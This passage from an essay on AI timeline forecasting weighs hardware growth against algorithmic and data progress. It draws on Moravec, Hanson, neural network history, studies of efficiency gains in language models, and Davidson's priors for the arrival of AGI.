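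The dates also hold only if the remaining researchers make every necessary discovery in time, and Moravec didn't believe ten people could. They would have 140 years of work between them instead of 20,000, so each year of work would have to produce about 140 times as much. He compared AI research to evolution, which he thought had needed at most 10¹⁸ survival experiments, failures included, to produce natural intelligence. Engineers were repeating that history about ten million times faster, but only because hundreds of thousands of people were making small contributions and occasionally large ones. He wrote that much of this was luck and that "luck depends on having enough lottery tickets."

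The ten researchers would be short of computing for trial runs too. They have the same total machine budget as the thousand, divided into larger shares, and they finish six years earlier. Because computing doubles every year, they could do only about a sixty-fourth as much total calculation by year 14 as the thousand could by year 20. So pooling machines helps if researchers need one very large computer, but hurts if they need many trials.

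Hanson called Moravec's scenarios the start of a model. Moravec hadn't said how many trials were needed, what resources each took, or how the number of trials depended on the number of researchers. Hanson wanted a production function that gave the rate of successful trials for any combination of people and MIPS. One could combine it with a hardware forecast and the number of trials required to work out the best research plan. Moravec's figures alone don't show whether 10, 125 or 1,000 researchers would reach human-level AI first.

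He added that if extra researchers never got in each other's way, the best plan would be to stop all AI research immediately and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap enough. The plan fails if the research needs a lot of time for steps that must happen one after another, and neither man tried to estimate how much time those steps need.

### Neural networks and the wrong kind of computer

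Neural networks are a useful test of Moravec's argument, because researchers had most of the main ideas decades before the networks worked well. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) traces backpropagation to 1963, with reinventions in 1976 and 1988. Convolutional networks, which look for the same small pattern everywhere in an image, date from 1982, and researchers first trained them with backpropagation in 1989. Most of the field didn't accept deep neural networks, those with many layers, as promising until about three decades after the early work. Most of these ideas date from the decades when, by Moravec's account, the computing power available to AI programs barely grew, so slow computers evidently delayed convincing demonstrations more than invention.

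Hooker uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than its rivals. Ordinary processors handled instructions largely one after another and often had to wait for data from memory. Training a neural network consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, which involves a huge number of simple calculations that can run side by side. Graphics chips (GPUs), developed for video games, are good at running such calculations in parallel. In 2012 Google used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later another team did the same task with two ordinary cores and four GPUs.

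One problem with Moravec's measure is that counting MIPS treats all computers as alike. Software mattered too. LISP and Prolog, the main programming languages of AI until the mid-1990s, suited programs made of logical rules but were clumsy for neural networks, which helped keep most researchers working on rule-based programs.

Researchers tried to build special hardware for neural networks in the late 1980s and 1990s, but without a consumer market nobody could afford to keep improving it. Hooker lists the Connection Machine among computers that were designed for logic programs and poorly suited to neural networks. Hillis remembers it differently, and backpropagation results from 1989 suggest that the machine ran neural networks fairly well.

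Hooker admits that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. Neural networks are the easy case, because the right hardware eventually arrived. Other ideas may have failed for lack of suitable hardware without anyone finding out.

### The missing data and methods

Geoffrey Hinton, who helped popularize backpropagation in 1986, blames hardware for much of the delay, but not all of it. *Neural Networks for Machine Learning*, a 2012 course by Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues, explains why most serious researchers had given up on backpropagation by the late 1990s. Computers were thousands of times too slow, labelled datasets were hundreds of times too small, the networks were too small, and researchers started training from badly chosen values. In his later slides, *Introduction to Deep Learning & Deep Belief Nets*, Hinton says that in 1986 computers were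 millions of times too slow and datasets thousands of times too small. He also lists a poor choice of the formula that turns an artificial neuron's input into its output. The bad starting values and the poor formula were mistakes of method, which faster chips alone would not have corrected.

AlexNet's victory in the 2012 ImageNet contest depended on both faster chips and a large collection of images. It was a convolutional network much like those Yann LeCun had built at Bell Labs in the 1990s, but much larger. According to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, LeCun's 1998 network had 60,000 parameters and AlexNet had 60 million. No chip of the early 1990s could have trained AlexNet, and even with a supercomputer, LeCun would not have had enough images to train it.

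Fei-Fei Li's team at Princeton and then Stanford built ImageNet, a collection of 14 million labelled images. The team first planned to hire students, but calculated that the labelling would take them more than 18 years. Paid workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing site did it in two years. It was ready in 2009, but the winners of the first two annual ImageNet contests barely improved on earlier work. In 2012 AlexNet got 16.4 per cent of the test images wrong, compared with 26.1 per cent for the next best team.

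Hsu (2025), in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*, concludes that neural networks, large datasets and GPUs each needed the others. He also writes that Alex Krizhevsky spent about a year adjusting and retraining AlexNet by trial and error on a computer in his bedroom.

That year is short compared with the 26 years since 1986. Nvidia had made its GPUs easy to program for work other than graphics in 2007, so AlexNet came only three years after both the chips and the images were available. After 1986, neural network researchers seem to have been waiting mostly for hardware and data.

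The earlier wait was for a good way to train networks with several layers. Researchers built simple networks in the late 1950s, but by the early 1970s most of the field had rejected the approach. Sometimes a single experiment misled researchers. In a recorded lecture, *The ups and downs of back propagation*, Hinton recalls that he, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams came up with backpropagation in 1981, tried it on one problem, got a poor result and dropped it. In 1985 he tried the same problem again and found that backpropagation worked pretty well.

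Karpathy (2022) separated the effects of methods, data and hardware more directly by rebuilding a network that LeCun's group had trained in 1989 to read handwritten digits. The original images are lost, so he used similar ones shrunk to the same size. He then applied the methods and the amount of data available in 2022 and counted the network's mistakes on 2,007 test digits.

| | 7,291 training images | 50,000 training images |
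|---|---|---|
| 1989 methods | 82 mistakes | 54 mistakes |
| 2022 methods | 32 mistakes | 24 mistakes |

Better methods alone removed about 60 per cent of the mistakes without enlarging the network, so researchers in 1989 lacked knowledge that their computers could have used. After those improvements, Karpathy ran out of easy gains. Many later inventions help only in much larger networks, and he concluded that a time traveller to 1989 would soon have needed a bigger computer.

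Even the gains in the table would have taken a lot of machine time. The original training took three days on a workstation. The improved methods would have taken almost twelve days. Using the old methods on the larger dataset would have required about 30 times as much training as the original, or roughly three months.

Slow training also made the better methods harder to find. One workstation could test about 120 variations of the network in a year, at three days each. Karpathy's laptop trained the network in 90 seconds and could have run all 120 in three hours. Slow experiments therefore explain some of the gaps in what researchers knew in 1989, and faster computers would have let them fill those gaps sooner.

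A supercomputer might not have helped much with this job. At the speed Witbrock and Zagha reported, the GF11 would have finished the training in about twelve seconds, but the network was too small to keep hundreds of processors busy. Karpathy had the same problem in 2022, when an A100, a powerful GPU, trained the network more slowly than his laptop did. These cases support Moravec's complaint about the Connection Machine.

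In *Conversation with an AI Researcher*, the blogger jefftk (2017) reports the views of a friend at a large industry laboratory, who thought progress depended almost entirely on hardware and data. The friend's example was AlphaGo, which mastered Go years earlier than many had expected, after a company put far more engineers and machines on the problem than anyone had before. This was roughly the concentration of resources Hanson had asked about, but the company added people as well as computers, so the case can't show which mattered more. The friend also guessed that researchers in the mid-1950s would have reached the AI of 2017 in ten to twenty years, instead of about sixty, if they had had 2017's hardware and data. This is only one person's guess, but it still allows a decade or two for working out by trial and error how to use the machines.

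## Do better algorithms replace hardware or depend on it?

Early AI researchers lacked both fast computers and good methods, and others have since tried to work out how much of the later progress came from each. A better algorithm gets the same result with less computing. If researchers can keep finding such algorithms whatever hardware they have, better algorithms can make up for a shortage of chips. But some algorithms may help only on large machines, or be discovered only when researchers have enough computing power to test them. In that case, progress in algorithms would slow whenever progress in hardware did.

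### Splitting the credit

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) covers chess and Go programs, physics simulations, factoring large numbers, two kinds of mathematical problem-solving software and some forms of machine learning. In many of these areas, gains from better algorithms were 50 to 100 per cent as large as gains from better hardware. The algorithmic gains mostly came in small steps, which formed a fairly smooth curve over the years.

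The data were noisy, and Grace could not choose all the examples at random. One example was mixed integer programming, which deals with planning problems where some quantities must be whole numbers. AI Impacts, a forecasting research group, notes that this field had attracted attention because it had improved so much.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) describes a test that Fichte, Hecher and Szeider ran in 2020 on programs that check whether a long logical formula can be true. They ran 2019 versions of these programs on computers from around 1999, and versions from the early 2000s on 2019 computers. Both combinations solved about the same number of problems, so twenty years of better algorithms were worth about as much as twenty years of better hardware.

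### Two answers from chess

Hippke made a similar comparison for chess in *Measuring hardware overhang*. On an ordinary PC processor from 1994, Stockfish, a leading modern program, could play as well as Deep Blue. That processor ran at roughly 70 MIPS, while Moravec rated Deep Blue at 3 million MIPS, about 40,000 times as much. But Deep Blue is an extreme comparison because its builders relied so heavily on special hardware. Compared with older programs in general, Hippke estimated the gain from modern algorithms at about a hundredfold.

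Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, used Hippke's measurements to compare Stockfish 8 with Fritz, which won the world computer chess championship in 1995. He avoided later versions of Stockfish because they contain a neural network trained in advance, and he wanted to count only the computing done during play. With Stockfish's algorithms, a team could have won in 1995 using about 50 times less compute than Fritz. With modern hardware and the old algorithms, it could have won by spending well over 1,000 times less. By this measure, hardware mattered several times more than software.

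But the answer reverses if the goal is to play as well as the programs of 2015. Christiano pointed out that more compute can't bring the old programs to that level, because each increase helps them less than the last. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an old program is rated 2,500, and that ten times the compute adds 200 points, the next tenfold increase adds 100, the next 50, and so on. Its rating will never pass 2,900, so no amount of hardware can make up for the better algorithm of a new program rated 3,200.

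One participant in the discussion guessed a rough formula from Hippke's graphs:

rating = log(log(compute)) + time

The first term is hardware and the second is software. If compute grows exponentially, log(compute) rises linearly with time, t. Ignoring constants, hardware then adds 1/t to the rating each year and software adds 1. Hardware therefore contributes more than software in the early years and less later, even though the rate of progress in each stays constant.

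Erdil and Besiroglu found the same effect in image recognition, in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022). The compute needed halved about every 7.7 months for 60 per cent accuracy, every 5.4 months for 84 per cent, and every three weeks for 88 per cent. Only the newest methods could reach 88 per cent with a reasonable amount of compute, so algorithms seemed to be improving extremely fast at that level.

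No existing program has reached human-level AI, so asking how to get there is more like asking in 1995 how to reach the chess strength of 2015. Whether hardware alone would be enough depends on how soon today's methods stop gaining much from more hardware, and we can't infer that from the chess results.

### Hanson's puzzle

In 2013 Robin Hanson noticed that algorithms and hardware seemed to improve at similar rates. This was odd, because huge companies design hardware in a coordinated way, while many small groups of specialists write algorithms. The table combines three examples Hanson quoted with two that Ho and colleagues describe. The last column compares growth rates, so 1 would mean algorithms and hardware improved equally fast.

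| Problem | Period | Speed-up from hardware | Speed-up from algorithms | Algorithm growth rate ÷ hardware growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production planning | 15 years | 1,000 | 43,000 | 1.5 |
| Sparse linear equations | 25 years | 10⁴ | 10⁶ | 1.5 |
| Motion of many interacting bodies | 30 years | 10⁷ | 10¹⁰ | 1.4 |
| Mixed integer programs | About 20 years | 20 | 50 | 1.3 |
| Linear programs | About 20 years | 20 | 9 | 0.7 |

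Hanson considered several explanations. Perhaps all digital technologies improve quickly, or perhaps better software helps people design both chips and algorithms. In the explanation he developed furthest, researchers always have plenty of decent ideas for better algorithms but can't explore most of them on the computers they have. Faster hardware lets them test more ideas, some of which turn out to be improvements. He later suggested that people may already know of better algorithms but can't use them yet. Some methods have high initial overhead and only outperform simpler ones on large problems.

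By 2013 chips were no longer getting much faster at doing one step after another, but they were still getting better at doing many steps at once. If hardware sets the pace in this way, Hanson expected, parallel algorithms would keep improving while progress on step-by-step algorithms slowed. Once parallel hardware slowed too, he expected progress on parallel algorithms to slow by a comparable amount. On this view, governments that wanted better software should subsidise hardware research, since better algorithms would follow anyway.

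The success of neural networks on graphics chips fits the first prediction. Linear and mixed integer programming fit it less well. According to Ho and colleagues, a 2022 review by Koch and others found that algorithms for these problems kept advancing rapidly after hardware gains had stalled. But this is only one field, and its researchers may still have been working through ideas that earlier hardware had made testable.

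Hanson's examples probably also overstate how closely algorithmic progress usually matches hardware progress, because people tend to write about the algorithms that did well. Sherry and Thompson studied more than 100 families of algorithms in 2021 and found that many had barely improved. For problems of moderate size, only 30 to 43 per cent had improved faster than hardware.

### Does hardware get the credit for methods that need it?

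Carl Shulman, who has written widely on AI forecasting, defended hardware-based forecasts in a discussion of Yudkowsky's dialogue. He accepted that progress depends on compute, human research and time, but argued that compute had grown by many orders of magnitude and the number of researchers by only a few. For example, if compute had grown a millionfold and research labour a hundredfold, and doubling either had helped equally, compute would account for six of the eight tenfold increases, and so for three quarters of the progress.

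The two inputs may not help equally, but because they grew together, we can't tell from their history alone how much each contributed. Shulman pointed to other evidence, including Christiano's chess comparison, experiments with AI models of different sizes, and what happened when graphics chips became available for research. He thought this evidence mostly favoured hardware, especially if one also counts software improvements that better hardware made possible.

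Another participant objected that Shulman was confusing labour with algorithms, because methods keep improving even if the number of researchers stays constant. Old methods can't match new ones just by using more compute. Nobody expects ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that followed simple scripts, to compete with GPT-3 if it runs on a big enough computer.

The reply was that each algorithm works well only within a certain range of compute. It may do little better than older methods below that range, and extra compute is mostly wasted above it. New algorithms use each operation somewhat more efficiently, but their main benefit is that they can use far more operations. On this view, most of GPT-3's advantage over ELIZA comes from hardware, even though nobody could have used that hardware without first inventing new methods.

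This accounting seems sound, but it can't show that hardware was the binding constraint. As the objector noticed, it assumes that researchers find a suitable method soon after each increase in compute. AlexNet did arrive within three years of the chips and images it needed. But if the next method takes thirty years, the eventual gain will still count as a gain from hardware, even though researchers had enough hardware for most of that time and lacked the method.

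Chess also shows that new methods don't always need new machines. Modern versions of Stockfish beat old programs on the same old computers, except on the oldest ones, which don't have enough memory to load Stockfish. Hippke found that slow hardware weakens chess programs based on neural networks more than it weakens other chess programs.

### Measuring progress in language models

Ho and colleagues made the best-known attempt to separate algorithms from hardware in language models. They collected over 400 models from 2012 to 2023, of which 231 came with the information they needed. They measured each model by its loss, which is how badly it predicts the next word of a text, and started from a standard formula:

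loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training text. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The other letters are constants. Ho and colleagues assumed that better algorithms make each parameter and each word of training text count for more, by a factor that grows exponentially over time.

"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Over ten years, that rate reduces the compute needed by a factor of about 22,000. The compute used for training had grown by a larger factor, about 10 million, so Ho and colleagues concluded that growth in compute had contributed more than better algorithms to the overall improvement.

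This became a standard estimate and is close to the threefold annual improvement that Alexander used to update Cotra's forecasts. But the formula assumes that an algorithm's advantage is the same in small and large training runs. Ho and colleagues also tried versions in which the benefit of scale changed over time or between types of model. These fitted almost as well, so they could not tell from the data whether the assumption was right.

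### Gains that appear only at large scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, built a small transformer with modern features and replaced the features one at a time with older ones, to measure how much more compute it then needed for the same result. Most of the improvements had cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. They also compared the transformer with an LSTM, which reads text one piece at a time while updating a running memory and was the leading kind of language model before the transformer. Together, all the changes since the LSTM cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate savings would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped.

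Adding published estimates for improvements the paper didn't test, such as better training data, raised the total to about 76. The figure to be explained was 22,000, nearly 300 times larger.

They then trained transformers and LSTMs of various sizes, from about 1.6 million parameters to between 20 and 29 million, and measured how the loss fell as they used more compute, C. Both followed the same kind of curve:

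loss − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

The 1.9 is an estimate of the loss that no model can remove. A model with a larger α gains more from extra compute, and α was 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. The transformer's advantage is how many times more compute the LSTM needs to reach the same loss. Setting the two losses equal shows that this advantage grows in proportion to C^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or about C^0.28, where C is the LSTM's compute, so each tenfold increase in C nearly doubles the advantage.

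In the small experiments, the advantage rose from a factor of 7.9 at an easy target to 29 at a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves to larger runs and estimated a factor of about 77 at the amounts of compute used in 2017. At the amounts used in 2023, they estimated that switching from an LSTM to an early transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352.

The second large gain came from dividing compute better between the size of a model and the amount of text it trains on. In 2020 Kaplan and others had recommended spending most of any increase in compute on bigger models. In 2022 Hoffmann and others found that model size and training text should grow in equal proportion, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling after the model they trained. The earlier recommendation was wrong partly because the experiments behind it were too small. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that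 the correction reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 at the scale of 2023, assuming that companies had been following the earlier rule.

Together, the algorithmic improvements reduced the compute needed for training by a factor of 3,360, or about 2.1 times a year. The transformer and the Chinchilla rule accounted for 88 per cent of that gain on a logarithmic scale. In a training run of only 10¹⁶ FLOP, all the improvements together would have reduced compute by a factor of about 20. Ten years of Moore's law, the doubling of hardware performance about every two years, would have given a factor of 32.

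Measured algorithmic progress depends on which older algorithm is used for comparison. Suppose a company invents nothing new after 2023 but trains a larger transformer each year. Its algorithms will seem to become 63 per cent more efficient annually when compared with an LSTM, because the gap widens with scale, but they won't improve at all when compared with the transformer it already had. Some of the progress that forecasters attributed to a steady flow of new ideas may therefore have come from using a few old ideas on growing hardware.

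Researchers needed large computers to see the transformer's full value, but perhaps not to discover it. Its advantage was already visible at about 10¹⁵ FLOP. The typical 500-MIPS machine in Moravec's 1998 survey could have done that much computation in about 23 days, counting one instruction as one FLOP. Researchers at the time lacked the idea, and searching for it would have been slow, because each machine could have tested only about 16 such designs a year.

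### How far can these results be trusted?

Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight V100 chips and had to extend the curves by about five orders of magnitude to reach the compute used in 2023, which magnifies small errors. If the difference between the two values of α were 25 per cent smaller or larger, the total gain would fall to 485 or rise to about 36,000, even with the curve fixed to the measured result at 10¹⁶ FLOP. The two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the gain across that range. LSTMs might also have scaled better if researchers had spent as many years tuning them as they have spent on transformers.

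Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, pointed out a different problem with Ho and colleagues' approach. Their formula treats all laboratories in a given year as equally skilled. If the most skilled laboratories also use the most training data, the formula attributes to data some of the gains that came from their methods, and so understates algorithmic progress. If skilled laboratories instead use less data because they need less, the formula overstates progress.

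Whitfill simulated both cases with a true improvement of 45 per cent a year. The method's estimate was 16.5 per cent when the correlation between skill and data was 0.5, and 93 per cent when it was −0.5.

Some evidence suggests that the estimate overstates algorithmic progress. Controlled experiments put β, which measures how much extra data helps, at about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues had estimated 0.04. A rough first correction would make algorithmic progress nine times slower, which, if applied to the whole estimate, would reduce the yearly gain from 2.7-fold to about 12 per cent. Whitfill warned that the two values of β could differ for many other reasons, and Ho and colleagues had attributed the difference to the scale of the models in their data. The 12 per cent figure is therefore unreliable, but the correction shows how much the estimate depends on an assumption about who trains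 large models.

Experiments like those of Gundlach and colleagues avoid this problem, since the experimenters decide how much compute each method gets. These experiments have been small so far because large ones are expensive.

### Better data

Some of the improvement attributed to algorithms comes from better training text. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that better data accounts for most of it. He compares Llama 2, an older model trained mostly on lightly filtered web pages, with Qwen3, which was trained on vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and quiz questions. Llama 2 probably contains more information about internet spam, but models aren't tested on that.

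Dwarkesh Patel and Han tested the idea in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026). They took one publicly known model design and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models with different combinations of the two, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP each, and scored them on ten fairly easy sets of questions. At the largest size, better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better model designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

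Together, though, the newest design and the newest data improved efficiency by 57 per cent a year, or about 15 times over the six years. Multiplying the separate gains of 12 and 3.7 times would give 44. As in the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, multiplying separate improvements overstates the total.

Patel and Han don't conclude that work on model design was unimportant. Many of the design changes keep large training runs from breaking down or running out of memory. Small experiments can't show that benefit because small runs rarely have those problems. Careful data selection may matter less for large models, which have room to learn from messier text, so the share due to data could be quite different at the size companies use.

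Better data can also hide the use of hardware. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the abilities of a larger model, BERT, with 3 per cent of its training compute. That is a saving of more than thirtyfold, but it leaves out the compute needed to train BERT first.

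### Later estimates

Anson Ho, who co-led the 2024 study, wrote the Epoch AI article in February 2026 and now thinks progress is faster than he first estimated. His best guess is that the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold each year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true factor is between 2 and 50. This estimate includes post-training, the later stages in which companies train a model to follow instructions and reason through problems. The 2024 study covered only pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict text.

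In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and others combined scores from many tests. Their main method gave an estimate of sixfold algorithmic progress a year, but estimates from direct comparisons between models ranged from twofold to 400-fold. They also had too few models of different sizes to tell whether the gains depended on scale.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | What it covers |
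|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 2.7-fold | Pretraining, 2012–2023 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1-fold | A list of known pretraining improvements, with compute growing each year |
| Patel and Han | 1.6-fold | Public designs and data, in runs of up to 10¹⁹ FLOP |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6-fold | Mostly pretraining, judged by test scores |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold | All training, as one researcher's best guess |

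The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Even when published figures agree, the agreement may be a coincidence. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* discusses three sources whose figures imply halving times of six to eight months, but two concern the cost of training a model and the third concerns the cost of running one.

These differences matter a great deal for the forecasts based on biological anchors. If methods have improved twofold each year, the largest runs of 2026 are equivalent to about 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 methods. At threefold, they are equivalent to about 10³⁰ FLOP, and at tenfold, about 3 × 10³³. The lowest figure is a hundredth of Cotra's short-horizon median. The highest is well above that median and only a factor of ten below her medium-horizon one. If the gains depend on scale, no single conversion rate is right for both small and large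 runs.

### If the hardware stopped growing

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published in August 2026, uses figures from an earlier version of the study by Gundlach and colleagues to estimate how quickly algorithms would have improved with fixed compute. With compute growing as it did, algorithmic efficiency doubled about every 7 months. If training runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, it would have doubled about every 13 months. Nearly all of the progress at fixed compute came from the switch to the transformer, so there would have been much less in a period without a discovery of that size.

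The savings from better algorithms may depend on scale more than Gundlach and colleagues estimated, because they counted mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each piece of text, as a fixed twofold saving. Forethought cites two later estimates, 7-fold at 10²² FLOP and 20-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP, and in both studies the saving kept growing with compute.

More compute can also make good ideas easier to recognise. Forethought imagines that nobody had invented the transformer before 2026. With the compute available by then, even a badly built one might have beaten an LSTM by a factor of 100 instead of 1,000, which would be very hard to miss. In a small experiment, the same mistakes could have hidden the advantage completely. Researchers with more compute can therefore get by with less skill at picking ideas, as we would expect from Hanson's explanation.

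Cunningham and colleagues use a simple formula to show the extreme case:

capability = min(A, T) × T

A is the quality of the algorithms, T is training compute, and "min" means the smaller of the two. If A is 100 and T is 10, capability is 10 × 10, or 100. Raising A to 1,000 changes nothing, because there isn't enough compute to use the better algorithms. Better algorithms therefore can't substitute for hardware when T is smaller than A. Raising T to 100 instead lifts capability a hundredfold, to 10,000. Once T exceeds A, more compute still helps, but less. Raising T from 100 to 1,000 lifts capability only tenfold, to 100,000.

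They doubt that the real world is this extreme. Researchers may have found algorithms that suit large computers because they expected to have them. They had little reason to look for methods that get more out of a fixed amount of compute, as some university laboratories do. If chips stopped getting more plentiful, companies might start looking for such methods, and past progress would be a poor guide to what they found.

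Recent experience offers a partial test. Ho notes that AI systems improved in the year before his article even though training compute grew little, and he thinks better data explains this more easily than algorithms that depend on scale do. But Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. Companies therefore probably had much more compute for testing ideas and producing that data.

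## How does exponential hardware growth change what we should expect?

The compute used to train the most notable AI models has grown about 4.1 times a year since 2010, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). When a yearly amount grows that fast, nearly all of the total is recent. If the world used 64 units of compute on AI this year, 16 last year, 4 the year before, and so on back, the total would be about 85 units. Three quarters of that would be from this year, and 94 per cent from this year and last year combined.

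Researchers have been trying to build human-level AI since about 1956, when a summer workshop at Dartmouth College launched the field. If compute is what matters, their seventy years of failure are weak evidence that they will fail again next year, because for most of that time they had far less compute than is available now. We can learn very little from a failure on a 1-MIPS machine in 1980 about what people can do with a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP.

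Treating every operation as an equal chance of success would go too far. Under that assumption, if compute grows fourfold each year, next year would hold three times as many chances as all of history so far. Anyone who is unsure of the required compute by many orders of magnitude needs a more cautious rule.

### Equal odds for each order of magnitude

One such rule gives every tenfold increase in compute the same chance of being the one that is enough. Statisticians call this a flat prior over orders of magnitude. A prior is the probability someone assigns before looking at more specific evidence. Suppose human-level AI needs somewhere between 1 and 10¹² times the compute of today's largest training run. That range covers 12 orders of magnitude, so each has a one in twelve chance.

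Fourfold annual growth covers about 0.60 orders of magnitude a year (log₁₀ 4), so the chance of success in the first year is 0.60 ÷ 12, or 5 per cent. Growth used to be much slower. In the 2020 talk *Reasons you might think human-level AI is unlikely to happen soon*, Bergal estimated that under Moore's law a dollar bought about 1.4 times as much computing each year. That rate covers only 0.15 orders of magnitude a year, which gives a first-year chance of 1.2 per cent.

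| Yearly growth | Orders of magnitude a year | Chance in the first year | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold (Moore's law) | 0.15 | 1.2% | 12% |
| 4-fold | 0.60 | 5.0% | 50% |
| 5-fold | 0.70 | 5.8% | 58% |
| 10.7-fold (effective compute, by Alexander's figures) | 1.03 | 8.6% | 86% |

After ten years of fourfold annual growth without success, half the range has been ruled out and the chance of success in the following year is 10 per cent. Under this rule, failure makes success next year more likely because the forecaster has assumed that the range has an end. A range of 24 orders of magnitude would halve every figure in the table, and so would a 50 per cent chance that no amount of compute is enough. The main reason to think the range ends at all is the estimates based on brains and evolution, which run from 10²⁴ to 10⁴¹ FLOP.

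### Davidson's trials

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, built a method that needs no end point. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956 and learned each year only how much people had put into AI research and that they hadn't yet succeeded. He then asked what probability this person should assign in 2021 to artificial general intelligence (AGI) arriving by 2036. By AGI he meant programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money than a human would cost, which is a slightly stricter standard than human-level AI.

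The traditional answer is Laplace's rule of succession. After n failures and no successes, it puts the chance that the next trial succeeds at 1/(n + 2). With one trial a year from 1956 to 2020, that is 1/66, which adds up to a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2036. But the same rule would have given the Dartmouth researchers a 50 per cent chance of success in their first year and 91 per cent in their first ten. Davidson replaced it with a more general formula:

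chance that the next trial succeeds = 1/(N + n/v)

The chance of success on the first trial is 1/N, and n is again the number of failures. The last term, v, controls how quickly failures lower the chance. Suppose someone starts with a chance of 1 in 100 and sees 100 failures. If v is 1, the chance falls to 1 in 200, but if v is 10, it falls only to 1 in 110. Setting N to 2 and v to 1 gives Laplace's rule.

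Davidson mostly used 1 for v and 300 for N. He chose 300 by comparing AGI with other ambitious technologies, mathematical conjectures and inventions that transformed work, and he called all these arguments fairly weak. With those values, 64 years of failure lower the yearly chance of success only from 1/300 to 1/364, because the person in isolation never expected quick success. The chance of success in the 16 years to 2036 is about 4 per cent. In this framework, that chance is well below 5 per cent only if the person believed in 1956 that AGI would probably take many centuries.

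A trial doesn't have to be a year. Davidson also tried a 1 per cent rise in the total researcher-years spent on AI so far, and a 1 per cent rise in the largest amount of compute anyone had used to develop an AI system. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) sets out his results side by side:

| What counts as a trial | Low estimate of AGI by 2036 | Central estimate | High estimate |
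|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1.5% | 4% | 9% |
| A 1% rise in total researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| A 1% rise in the largest amount of compute | 2% | 15% | 25% |

The estimates rise because AI has grown unusually fast. Davidson assumed that AI researcher-years grew 11 per cent a year, compared with 4.3 per cent for American research in general, so more trials fit into each year. Compute grew even faster. He also gave half the weight in the compute estimate to versions in which the trials began only recently, when someone could first afford to run a brain-sized program for two weeks. Those versions exclude the failures of the 1960s and 1970s.

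To base his estimate on compute, Davidson assumed that about five doublings of compute are worth one doubling of research effort. He relied on OpenAI's finding that better algorithms cut the compute needed for an image-recognition test 44-fold in seven years, or about five and a half doublings, while total researcher-years roughly doubled. If spending on training grows slowly, this assumption puts the probability of human-level AI by 2036 at 7 per cent. The probability would be 13 per cent if one doubling of compute were worth one of research, and 4.4 per cent if it took ten, which is almost the same as the estimate based on calendar years. So this method gives a high probability only for people who already think compute matters a lot.

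Davidson gave each kind of trial some weight, allowed for the possibility that AGI is impossible, and estimated an 8 per cent chance of AGI by 2036, with a plausible range from 1 to 18 per cent. His slower spending path implied that the largest training run would use about 2,200 times as much compute in 2036 as in 2020. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that this compute has already grown about 10,000-fold since 2020.

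He also deliberately left out evidence about how close AI systems are to the goal. That was defensible in 2021, but models can now do some software tasks that take a skilled person more than a day, so 8 per cent looks much too low as a forecast. His argument that old failures count for little doesn't depend on that figure.

### If experiments are the trials

Davidson didn't count experiments as trials, but his method extends to them easily. If small experiments of a fixed size are enough, their number grows with available compute, and the argument for compute applies to them almost unchanged.

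Near-frontier experiments get bigger as the largest models do. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's total compute grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. Frontier training runs have been growing about fivefold a year. At those rates, the number of full-size runs OpenAI had enough compute to do each year stayed flat or fell slightly. Sequential rounds of experiments may not become much more frequent either.

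If trials arrive at a steady pace, counting them in Davidson's formula is equivalent to counting calendar years. With 70 failures by the end of 2026, the chance of success in the next ten years is 2.6 per cent. The result is similar if the prior for the total number of rounds needed is flat on a log scale between 1 and 100 times the number so far. Ten more years raise the total from 70 years' worth to 80, which is 0.06 of the two orders of magnitude in that range, or about 3 per cent. By comparison, fourfold growth in compute gave 50 per cent over the same decade.

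However, experiments on very weak computers may have taught researchers little about human-level AI. If useful experiments began with AlexNet in 2012, researchers have had only 14 years of them, and ten more would give about a 12 per cent chance of reaching human-level AI. A forecaster who thinks experiments are the constraint still has to decide when hardware became good enough for experiments to be useful.

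### The "AI and Compute" debate

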